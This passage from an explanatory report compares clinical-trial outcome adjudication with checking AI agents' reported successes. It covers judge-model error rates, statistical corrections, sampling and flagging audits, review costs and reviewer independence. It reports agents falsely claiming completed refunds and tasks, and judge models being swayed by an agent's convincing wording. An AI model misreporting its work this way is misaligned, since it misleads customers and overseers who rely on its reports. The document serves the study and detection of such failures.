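| Failures passed, as a share of all tasks | 1.5% | 16% |
| Measured success rate | 68% | 73% |

Judging more tasks would not fix this ranking, because it reduces only chance variation. A larger panel would help only if its members did not find agent B's failures equally convincing.

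A judge's error rates do differ between agents, though the known differences are smaller than in this example. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested 15 automatic evaluators on agents' runs that experts had labelled. One, a GPT-4o judge, accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. If it also rejected 5% of each agent's successful runs, an agent that succeeded 66% of the time could score 69%, ahead of one that succeeded 70% of the time but scored 68%.

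It is hard to predict which agents benefit when evaluators accept failures as successes. When agents failed the same tasks, the evaluators were more likely to accept a stronger agent's failure, perhaps because it was more convincing. This would exaggerate a stronger agent's lead. But the evaluators also accepted more failures on tasks that other agents had solved (23% to 26%, against 12.4% on tasks that no other agent solved). Weaker agents fail more of those tasks, so this pattern favours them.

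### Recovering the true rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the company can rearrange the formula to find the true success rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

For agent B, this gives (0.73 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55 = 0.60, which restores the correct ranking. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. The denominator is also the factor by which errors shrink the difference between two groups in a trial.

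In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of tasks whose true outcomes are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the result and a way to choose calibration tasks that narrows it. The uncertainty can be large. Suppose experts check 50 of agent B's failures and find that the judge passed 20 of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 40%, but a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 54% would fit the data. Even if the other figures are exact, agent B's corrected success rate could be anywhere from 47% to 67%.

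*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes less stable as the judge gets worse at separating successes from failures. With agent A's judge, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes 1.1 points after correction. If both of the judge's error rates were 45%, the same one-point error would become 10 points.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case involving an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. A gate that passes everything has a false-positive rate of 100% and a false-negative rate of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and no correction can recover the true rate.

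The judge model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the company had built the gate to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect. Adding more judges would have produced more notes without changing the result.

Correcting for a judge's errors can also go wrong when the error rates were measured on different work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points raised by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 pairs of points and used them to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, which they acknowledge assumes that the error rates are the same throughout. This assumption is riskier for agents, because *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that a judge's errors depend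 on which agent it is judging.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting an agent's score only when the calibration set covers that agent, and otherwise reporting a range of possible rates. When the evidence is not enough to rank one agent above another, the paper recommends reporting the ranks each could hold. Its authors had not yet tried the method on real evaluations with live judge models.

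If experts review a random sample of the agent's own tasks, there is no need to use judge error rates measured elsewhere. Suppose experts find that 62% of the sample succeeded, while the judge passed 75% of the sample and 73% of all tasks. The judge's pass rates suggest the sample was slightly easier than average, so the simplest correction subtracts the two-point difference from the experts' 62%, giving 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version in which the size of the correction depends on how informative the judge is.

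### Reviewing only claimed successes

Many trials send only suspected events to the committee. Kahan and colleagues advise against this. Suppose investigators miss 20% of events and wrongly report 10% of non-events, while a central assessor has error rates of 5% each way. If their errors are unrelated, the combined rates are:

- False positives: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, because both have to make the mistake.
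- False negatives: 0.20 + 0.05 − (0.20 × 0.05) = 24%, because either can lose a real event.

A true difference of 20 percentage points between the groups would appear as about 15, or as 18 if the central assessor reviewed everyone. Reviewing only suspected events does about as well as reviewing everyone when investigators miss no more than about 5% of events, but then a committee is less needed. Kahan and colleagues point out that reviewing only suspected events means trusting investigators to decide that an event did not happen, but not that it did. They suggest that if a committee cannot review everything, investigators should refer every case except definite non-events.

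For agents, the equivalent is to review only the tasks that the agent reports as successful. This catches false claims of success but misses real successes that the agent did not claim. On the computer tasks, qwen3.7-plus solved 290 of 361 tasks (80%) but did not claim 23 of those. If a judge with 5% error rates reviewed only the claimed successes, the measured success rate would be about 71%, compared with 77% if it reviewed every task.

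Referring every task except those the agent reports as failed would solve the problem for this agent, which never reported a failure. It would work less well for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose figures imply that at least 12 of the 142 tasks it reported as failed had succeeded.

Whether missing unclaimed successes matters depends on the purpose of the review. Missing one lowers the agent's score, but the customer still has the money. A shop that mainly wants to find customers who were wrongly told they had been paid can safely review only claimed successes. Reviewing only admitted failures or complaints would work much worse, because the shop would miss every false success that the customer had not noticed.

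### Random audits in cancer trials

A random sample doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. Cancer researchers have developed detailed sampling methods because central review of every scan is expensive. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* found that only 47% of 237 large trials used blinded central review for progression-free survival.

FDA guidance allows blinded reviewers to audit a random sample of scans if the trial's organisers plan the audit in advance, including how they will look for bias. If the sample cannot rule out bias, the reviewers have to examine all the scans. Dodd reports in *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials* that the FDA's advisers supported audits in 2012 but opposed dropping central review altogether. They thought that an audit, and the "threat" of a full review, would help to prevent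 bias. That threat might influence the company that sells an AI agent, even though it may not influence the agent itself.

*Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology* (Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, 2015) describes an audit that samples separately from patients whose cancer the investigator judged to have grown and from those whose cancer the investigator judged had not. The audit can therefore find growth that investigators missed as well as growth they reported wrongly. It then compares the treatment effect calculated from the reviewers' verdicts with the effect calculated from the investigators'.

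In sample-size calculations for a trial of 500 patients, the audit had at most a 10% chance of clearing the trial if a full review would have found the reviewers' hazard ratio at least 25% higher than the investigators', which counted as an unacceptable difference. If a full review would have found no difference, the audit had a 47% chance of clearing the trial with a sample of 100 patients, 76% with 200 and 96% with 300. A small audit is therefore likely to lead to a full review even when there is no difference to find.

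The savings also depend on the size of the treatment effect. *An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error* (2013) applied another method to five completed trials. In a trial of 722 patients with a large effect (a hazard ratio of 0.48), reviewers needed to check 28% of the data on average. In the other four, which had smaller effects, they needed to check 57% to 100%. Audit methods can also miss bias. In a carcinoid tumour trial that Dodd describes, comparing how often investigators and reviewers disagreed in each treatment group consistently failed to detect it.

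Most cancer trials would probably pass. *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) found that the central reviewers' hazard ratio was on average 4.4% higher than the investigators', or 6.2% higher in open-label comparisons. The two assessments led to the same statistical conclusion in 40 of 46 comparisons. In five of the other six, only the investigators' result was significant. The researchers worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, companies that would save money with less central review, but their estimate is close to the 5% bias in the independent analysis of 114 trial reports described earlier. But it may understate the bias in trials without central review if investigators take more care when they expect a check.

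Agents' own reports are much less reliable than these investigators' readings, so they would often fail an audit. A shop would learn more by using a sample to estimate the success rate. If the true rate is about 85%, a sample of 200 refunds gives an estimate within about 5 percentage points, whether the agent has handled 5,000 refunds or 5 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two agents with success rates of 85% and 80%, the shop would need to review about 900 refunds by each agent.

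Random sampling also tends to miss rare harms. If reviewers find no forbidden refunds among 200 randomly sampled refunds, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 75,000 of 5 million refunds.

### Flagging suspicious tasks

To find rare failures, a team can have reviewers check the tasks most likely to have failed. Advani tested this with the simple word-pattern program that had outperformed judge models at detecting false successes. The test covered real successes and tasks the agent had falsely reported as successful.

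| Share of tasks flagged | False successes found by the program | Program's flags that were right | False successes found by the best judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% |

At a flag rate of 10%, half the program's flags were wrong, so a person still had to review them. Even so, the flagged tasks contained about seven times as many false successes as a random sample of the same size would have.

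The program needs training examples from the kind of work it will check. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse, its area under the curve fell to about 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, a similar program reached 0.79 to 0.83. An agent's wording also changes between versions, so a shop would have to keep checking that the flags still work.

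A worked example shows how the four ways of choosing tasks compare. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds. It reports 900 as complete, of which 63 are false successes, and 100 as failed, of which 10 actually went through. The true success rate is 84.7%. If the reviewers make no mistakes and the flagging works as well as in Advani's test, the results are:

| Tasks reviewed | Number of reviews | False successes found | Resulting success rate |
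|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 63 | 84.7% |
| Claimed successes | 900 | 63 | 83.7% |
| Random sample | 90 | About 6 | 84.7% on average, give or take 7 points |
| Flagged claims | 90 | About 45 | 85.5%, if every other report stands |

The estimate from flagging is close to the true success rate here partly because two errors offset each other. Flagging misses 18 false successes, which raises the estimate, and nobody checks the 10 refunds wrongly reported as failed, which lowers it. The shop could not know this from the flagged cases alone. If the agent's wording changed and the program found fewer false successes, the success rate would appear to rise.

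Combining flags with a random sample avoids this. The shop could review all 90 flagged refunds and a random tenth of the other 910. Each error in the random tenth then counts as ten, because each of the 910 refunds had a one-in-ten chance of selection. On average, the sample would contain about two of the 18 missed false successes, which is enough to show that the flags are incomplete but too few to estimate the number precisely. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* also recommends sampling with known probabilities, which makes this weighting possible.

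### Probabilities instead of votes

Reviewers can also get more information from each task by recording how sure they are. The statistician Frank Harrell argues in *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency* that forcing adjudicators to choose between yes and no throws information away. He ranks four methods from most to least informative:

1. Average the adjudicators' probabilities and use the average in the analysis.
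2. Average the probabilities, then convert the average to yes or no.
3. Use the share of adjudicators who voted yes.
4. Take a majority of yes or no votes.

If three judges put the probability that a refund succeeded at 90%, 45% and 45%, a majority vote fails it by two to one, although the average probability is 60%. Forcing judges to choose pass or fail can also distort a success rate. If 100 unclear refunds each have a 60% chance of having succeeded, judges who pass anything above 50% will count all 100 as successes, while adding up the probabilities gives an expected 60.

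When an analysis needs a definite answer for each case, Harrell suggests repeating it several times, each time assigning the uncertain cases at random according to their probabilities, and then combining the results. A case with a probability of 60% would count as an event in about six of ten repetitions. Harrell cites the work of experts who used probabilities when they reassessed hospitalisations in PARAGON-HF.

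These gains depend on the judges' probabilities matching actual success rates. Of the refunds that a judge gives an 80% chance of having succeeded, about 80% should have succeeded, and a shop can check this against its random sample. Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. If a false confirmation convinces all three, their average will give a failed refund a high probability of success.

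## What does adjudication cost, and can AI do it?

Every extra review costs money, so a trial or a company has to decide when another is worth paying for. Published cost figures are rare. In *Cost-benefit of outcome adjudication in nine randomised stroke trials*, Godolphin, Bath and colleagues estimated the cost of adjudication for trials with 25,436 participants in total, then divided each trial's adjudication cost by the number of events its adjudicators had corrected.

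### The price of a correction in stroke trials

The researchers asked each trial's authors how long an adjudication took, how many times adjudicators assessed each event and what the adjudicators earned. They calculated the cost of that time, then added a £10 fee per adjudication, £40 per event for four hours of administrative work, £650 to set up a file-sharing website, and the cost of the time staff spent resolving disagreements.

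TARDIS, a trial of drugs that prevent clots, had the highest total. Its adjudicators assessed each of 1,656 events twice, taking 10 minutes each time.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators' time | 552 hours × £49.40 | £27,269 |
| Fees | 3,312 adjudications × £10 | £33,120 |
| Coordination | 1,656 events × £40, plus £650 | £66,890 |
| Disagreements | Staff time | £8,349 |
| Total | | £135,627 |

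Adjudication cost £135,627 in total and corrected 34 events, so each correction cost about £3,989. Coordination made up half of the total, and the adjudicators' time only a fifth.

Three of the nine trials spent more than £100,000. The cost per correction ranged from £635 in PROGRESS to £4,116 in NASCET. In PROGRESS, adjudicators spent 15 minutes on each of 992 events and corrected 98. In NASCET, they assessed 436 events twice, spent two hours on each assessment and corrected 27. The mean cost per correction was £2,295, but this counts each trial equally, whether it had two corrections or 98, and leaves out two small trials that had none. Dividing the cost of all nine trials by their 303 corrections gives about £1,600.

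These estimates are rough because the trials span 30 years and some authors were recalling adjudications from decades earlier. Godolphin and colleagues also assumed the £40 for coordination because they could not measure it. Another trial's figure was about £55, which would raise the TARDIS estimate to about £4,700 per correction.

Counting corrections is also a poor measure of benefit. It counts every changed verdict as an improvement, even if the committee was wrong or the changes did not alter the treatment effect. It omits errors that investigators avoided because they expected a check. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* adds that committees can identify investigators who need more training.

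Hata and colleagues say adjudication probably cost more than a million dollars in ADVANCE, the diabetes trial whose committee left the main results almost unchanged. Most of the money went on collecting extra records from hospitals, translating documents, paying adjudicators and coordinating their work. The committee rejected 366 patients' main outcomes and added 48, so the cost was an average of at least about $2,400 per change.

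A million dollars, however, is about $90 for each of ADVANCE's 11,140 participants. Large cardiovascular trials used to support a drug's approval cost over $35,000 per participant on average, according to the American College of Cardiology feature *AI and The Changing Landscape of Clinical Trials*. ADVANCE may have cost less, but adjudication is still likely to be a small part of a big trial's budget. A sponsor could reasonably pay for it even if it had only a small chance of preventing a wrong conclusion.

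### AI adjudicators in heart trials

Several groups have tested whether AI can take over the reading by running their systems on files from completed trials and comparing the results with the committees' verdicts.

Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues built Auto-MACE, a system that combines two models (*Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials*, 2025). OpenAI's o1-mini classifies the event, and a second model, which the researchers trained on past adjudications, estimates how confident the system should be. They tested Auto-MACE on PARADISE-MI, a trial of two drugs in 5,661 heart attack patients.

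| Type of event | Files | Agreement with the committee | Share of confident verdicts | Agreement when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 455 | 86% | 69% | 97% |
| Possible heart attacks | 659 | 76% | 46% | 89% |
| Possible strokes | 167 | 84% | 81% | 88% |

These figures imply that Auto-MACE's decisions matched the committee's in only about 60% to 70% of low-confidence cases, so the confidence score helps identify the cases that need a person. A committee that reviewed every low-confidence case would still have to read 41% of the files.

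Heart attacks were the hardest events to adjudicate. In the 2025 talk *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication*, Badrouchi said that the team's systems had difficulty extracting laboratory results such as troponin levels, which are central to the diagnosis.

*Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT-CEC, a system that can move from one trial to another. The researchers developed it on one trial, gave it 20 examples of each event type from a second trial, EUCLID, and then tested it on 13,885 suspected events there. On its own, ADAPT-CEC correctly classified 86.4% of the events that the committee had confirmed, compared with 76.3% for GPT-4 without any adaptation. When people judged the 30% of cases where ADAPT-CEC was least certain, the figure rose to 95.6%. All three approaches correctly rejected more than 99% of non-events.

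The 95.6% figure slightly overstates how well the combined approach performs. The committee's verdicts were the standard of comparison, so the 30% of cases that people judged were correct by definition.

In *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues tested a model on possible heart failure hospitalisations from DELIVER, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin. A later review, *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, puts the number of these cases at 1,597. The model agreed with the trial's committee on 83% of them, about as often as the second TECOS committee agreed with the first on the same kind of event. If people had reviewed the 16% of cases where the model was uncertain, agreement would have been 91%, which implies about 89% agreement on the cases the model would have decided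 alone.

All of these systems gave treatment effects close to the committee's:

| Trial | Adjudicator | Hazard ratio from AI (95% interval) | Hazard ratio from committee (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARADISE-MI | Auto-MACE | 0.91 (0.78 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05) |
| EUCLID | ADAPT-CEC alone | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| EUCLID | ADAPT-CEC and people | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.15) | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
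| EUCLID | GPT-4 | 1.06 (0.95 to 1.19) | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| DELIVER | Heart failure model | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.88) | 0.77 (0.67 to 0.89) |

EUCLID is a weak test of AI adjudication because its two treatments did about equally well, and errors spread evenly across the groups would not change that. GPT-4 missed almost a quarter of the confirmed events and still produced a similar ratio. The DELIVER result is more convincing because dapagliflozin had a clear effect and the model reproduced it.

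A model can agree with an adjudication committee on most cases and still overcount events. *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure* (Cunningham, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied a model from a single health system to 4,060 hospital stays in INVESTED, a trial of flu vaccines. The model agreed with the committee on 87% of them. But it counted 16% of the stays that the committee had rejected as heart failure hospitalisations, so its total would have been nearly 1,500, compared with the committee's 1,074. After further training on half of the trial's files, the model agreed with the committee on 93% of the rest, close to the 94% agreement between the committee's own reviewers.

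Other results are mixed. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that a specialised model did better than human adjudicators in a simulated comparison, though on simpler questions, such as whether a patient had died, gone into hospital or taken a medicine. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025), a study at the drug company Eli Lilly, reports that GPT-4 was right only 68% of the time when deciding whether deaths were cardiovascular. Another model scored GPT-4's explanations at 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency, so a coherent explanation was not good evidence of a correct verdict. Most of these tests used models that are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

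AI would cut the cost of adjudication by less than it cuts the adjudicators' reading. If it had judged 70% of the TARDIS events at no cost, the trial would have saved about £48,000 of the £135,627 it spent on adjudication, because staff would still have collected and prepared every file. AI might save an even smaller share of the time. *Time-dependent event accumulation in a cardiovascular outcome trial* found a median of 214 days between an event and the committee's verdict in a large diabetes trial. Hospitals typically took 68 days to report an event, staff took another 48 to send out the file, and the adjudicators took 13.

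### What happens when the model is bad

A trial may not discover until too late that its AI adjudicator works poorly. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, tested what would happen by deliberately using bad models. The researchers, who work at Novartis, used spinal X-rays from two trials in a form of arthritis. Normally two radiologists score each patient's spine independently, and an arbitration step settles large disagreements. The team compared this with two ways of using AI:

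- As an independent reader, the AI replaces the second radiologist, and its score counts towards the final one.
- As a supporting reader, the AI only decides whether a second radiologist is needed. If it agrees with the first radiologist, that score stands. If not, a second radiologist reads the X-rays, and the AI's score never counts.

With a properly trained model, both methods gave an average score of about 10, the same as two radiologists. The researchers then replaced it with a model that scored at random. With the AI as an independent reader, the average nearly doubled to 18.9. With the AI as a supporting reader, the average stayed about the same, but the cost rose to that of using two radiologists throughout.

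With a good model, a second radiologist still had to read 60% of the cases, and the total number of readings fell by only about a fifth if arbitration counts as one reading. The method also has a weakness that random scores could not reveal. If the model makes the same mistake as the first radiologist, the two will agree and no second radiologist will read the case.

### What regulators accept

In December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies in trials for a form of fatty liver disease. A pathologist must examine the whole image, accept or reject the AI's scores, and remain fully responsible for the reading. Europe's drug regulator, the EMA, had already adopted its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) that February. Under the opinion, one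 pathologist who verifies the tool's reading can replace a consensus of three. The EMA also requires the model to stay locked, and major changes may mean qualifying it again. A company that uses a commercial model to judge its agents has similar reason to keep using the same version, since an update could change the judge's error rates between reports.

No regulator appears to have accepted an AI system in place of a committee for judging whether patients had heart attacks or strokes. The FDA has written non-binding guidance on AI that produces data for its decisions, but it was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026). The FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, but the law firm McGuireWoods notes that these are not formal guidance.

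### Applying the formula to agents

Godolphin and colleagues' method works for any kind of review:

cost per correction = (set-up cost + number of reviews × price per review) ÷ number of errors corrected.

Suppose an agent reports 10,000 refunds as complete, and 700 of these reports are false. A program flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find 500 false successes among those, roughly the yield of Advani's word-pattern program when it flagged a tenth of the tasks. For the price, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, provide a review time. Their annotators took about 20 minutes per trajectory on τ-bench's shop tasks. At an assumed $60 an hour, a review costs $20. Leaving out set-up costs, each correction costs

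1,000 × $20 ÷ 500 = $40.

This could be too low, because the annotators in *Counsel* only checked errors that a judge model had already flagged. Searching a whole trajectory for errors would take longer. If collecting and preparing the records cost as much as reviewing them, as in TARDIS, the figure would double to $80. But an agent's trajectory is already digital, so a shop would probably spend less on collection and preparation than a trial does.

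The average also hides how quickly the cost rises. If the program ranks the refunds from most to least suspicious and performs as it did in Advani's test, the first reviews find far more errors than the later ones:

| Refunds reviewed | False successes found | Cost of each at $20 a review | Cost of each at $120 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 most suspicious | 360 | $28 | $167 |
| Next 500 | 140 | $71 | $429 |
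| Next 1,000 | 120 | $167 | $1,000 |
| Remaining 8,000 | 80 | $2,000 | $12,000 |

### When one review takes hours

The $120 column applies to longer work. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours to annotate an agent's trajectory on SWE-bench. *MAADBench* (2026) breaks down what seems to be the same work: one person spent 40 minutes on the trajectory, and four others then checked the annotations for 20 minutes each. The two hours therefore include careful checking, and a single reader might need only a third of that time. At $60 an hour, a checked verdict costs $120, so reviewing 1,000 flagged tasks to find 500 errors costs $240 per correction instead of $40.

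Judging finished work can take just as long. For *GDPval* (2025), experts from various occupations ranked unlabelled work by people and AI models, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time. If qualified reviewers disagree that often, one reviewer's objection may not identify a real error, and the company has to pay for several opinions on each task.

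Judge models cost much less on short texts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives prices of $0.37 to $4.11 per 1,000 judgements for three general models and about one cent for a specialised one, with each judgement applying one criterion to a short text. At those prices, a first pass over 10,000 short tasks, with one judgement each, would cost at most about $41. For *PaperBench* (2025), where agents try to reproduce a research paper, the judge model cost about $66 per submission. At that rate, 10,000 submissions would have cost about $660,000, though prices have changed since then.

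Judge models could lower the cost most by sorting agents' work as ADAPT-CEC sorts suspected heart attacks, leaving the least certain cases to people. The clinical results may not carry over, because an agent's confident wording can lead a judge model to accept a failure, perhaps with high confidence, whereas doctors do not write hospital notes to persuade an AI adjudicator. People would therefore also have to check a random sample of the confident verdicts. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for cancer records, in which each clinician's review updates an estimate of how many errors remain. A team using judge models could use such an estimate to decide when to stop reviewing.

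Using AI only as a supporting reader would be safer but far more expensive, because a person has to read every case first. At $20 per case, reviewing 10,000 refunds would cost at least $200,000.

### Comparing the cost with the harm

Another batch of reviews is worth paying for if an uncorrected error does more harm, on average, than it costs to find one. The customer with the $989.70 tablet could lose the whole amount if the agent falsely reported a refund. If every refund were that large, a shop paying $20 a review should check the 2,000 most suspicious reports and leave the other 8,000, where each error would cost $2,000 to find. At $120 a review, the third batch would roughly break even. If the average refund were $30, only the first 500 reviews would be worth paying for, and only at $20 each.

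The size of the refund is a crude measure of harm. Some customers will notice the missing money and complain, so they lose time but still get the refund. Others will never shop there again. Work that takes hours to review can also do much more damage if it is wrong. One defect planted in OverclaimBench was a billing service that stored full card numbers, and a company would gladly pay $240 to find that before releasing the software.

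A correction also has to arrive in time. A verdict in a trial can take 214 days because it is needed only for the final analysis, but that is too long for a customer who is owed money.

Reviews also have to be cheap compared with the work itself. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents running on two models from 2024 and 2025 cost $0.94 and $2.39. A $20 review of every task would use up most of that saving, but reviewing one task in ten would add only $2 per task. If each review took two hours and cost $120, reviewing one in ten would add $12 per task, about half of what people charged, although tasks that take that long to review would also cost more to give to a person.

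Cost per correction is the wrong way to judge a random sample. Reviewing 200 of the 10,000 refunds at random would cost $4,000 and find about 14 false successes, or $286 each, seven times the price of finding them among the flagged refunds. But the shop could also use the sample to estimate what share of the agent's reports were true, to within about 4 percentage points. The 186 reviews that found nothing wrong would contribute as much to that estimate as the other 14.

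## Who can be an independent judge, and who should pay?

Whoever pays for these reviews often has a stake in the verdicts, and blinding the judge does not remove that stake. A judge who does not know which agent handled a refund may still work for the company that sells that agent. A judge is independent if no interested party chooses, pays or can dismiss them, and few judges meet all three conditions.

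A drug trial can tolerate judges who depend somewhat on the drug's maker because it compares two groups. Even if the maker pays the adjudication committee and the members want to please it, they can't favour the patients who took the drug without knowing who they are, and any general leniency affects both groups. A single agent's success rate has no comparison group, so a lenient judge would inflate it even without knowing the agent's name.

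### What regulators ask of committees

The main international standard for running clinical trials is ICH E6(R3), whose current European text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The trade publisher Citeline explains in a guide to the standard that adjudication committees should have written charters and scale their work to the trial's risks.

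The FDA has issued draft guidance on data monitoring committees, which follow a trial's results while it is running. These committees may see results for each treatment group, so the FDA does not want them to classify outcomes as well. It wants a separate adjudication committee that is blinded to treatment, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*. Clinical Leader (2024) reports that the agency strongly suggests that sponsors set up such a committee.

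The sponsor funds the trial, so it usually pays the committee too. Even with a charter and blinding, the sponsor still controls who the members are and what they are paid. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on blinding. If blinding fails, as critics suspect it did in PLATO, the committee's ties to the sponsor could affect its judgments.

### Paying an agent by the outcome

In customer service, the verdict on an agent's work can determine the bill. The software company Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions and carries out some tasks for them. Businesses pay for each outcome, and Intercom's software does the counting. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out the company's terms, which include these cases:

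| What happens | Charge to the business |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that Fin's answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| The customer is frustrated by the answer and just leaves | $0.99 |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to staff | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None |
| Fin passes the customer to staff because the business's instructions for that procedure require it | $0.99 |
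| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom deducts the earlier charge |

Intercom calls the second and third cases assumed resolutions. It also charges for a resolution when a customer asks for a person, if the business has told Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying at that point.

These rules could easily count a failure as a success. Suppose Fin tells the customer with the $989.70 tablet that the refund is on its way when it is not. The customer writes "OK, thanks" and leaves, which makes this a confirmed resolution. Two weeks later the money has not arrived, and the customer phones the shop. The terms promise a deduction if the customer returns to the same conversation, so the charge for the resolution may stay in place after a phone call.

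Intercom therefore has a conflict of interest. By default, it earns nothing when Fin passes a customer to staff, but it can earn $0.99 when Fin gives a wrong answer and the customer goes away. This doesn't show that Intercom inflates its counts, and a business that finds too many bad answers can stop using Fin.

The payments company Stripe, which supplies Intercom's billing software, makes the case for this pricing in a promotional article. Software companies often charge for each employee who uses a product. But if Fin let a business with 1,000 customer service staff manage with 200, Intercom's income would fall as its product became more useful. Charging for every conversation would make businesses pay for failures, and many were reluctant to buy an agent that might not work. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, argues that charging by outcome has built trust and focused the company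 on resolving more conversations, because Intercom succeeds only if its users do.

This argument is sound for failures that are counted as failures. When a customer asks for a person and gets one, Intercom bears the cost of the failed attempt, which it wouldn't if it charged for every conversation. The argument is much weaker for failures that are counted as resolutions, because the resolution rate rises when more customers give up quietly, not only when Intercom answers more questions correctly.

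A shop can check the resolutions it is billed for, since Intercom lets it open every conversation that led to a charge. The fees alone rarely justify the effort. At the $20 per review assumed earlier for a refund, checking 200 conversations costs $4,000, about the same as the fees for 4,000 resolutions. Protecting customers is a better reason to check, because they can lose far more than the $0.99 the shop pays per resolution.

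The shop isn't neutral either, because it pays less if it rejects more of Fin's resolutions. Its managers may have the opposite bias if they chose Fin and want the purchase to look successful. The customer knows best whether the money arrived, but affects the count only by replying or coming back.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the party under review no longer chooses or pays its reviewer. In Gujarat, India, certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

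| | Usual system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Very few people | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again without warning |
| What the fee could depend on | Whether the plant liked the report | Nothing in the first year, and accuracy in the second |

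In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Across the pollutants, 29% of the usual audits falsely reported a reading within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

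About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new arrangement, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which would explain why the dirtiest ones responded most.

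Many audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work in the two groups of plants, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation. An auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them received about 21,000 rupees more per audit but spent about 26,000 more on travel, samples and laboratory tests, so honest work was not more profitable on average.

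Under the usual system, auditors already needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting while the plants still chose and paid their auditors and almost nobody repeated the measurements. A code of conduct for people who judge agents could fail in the same way.

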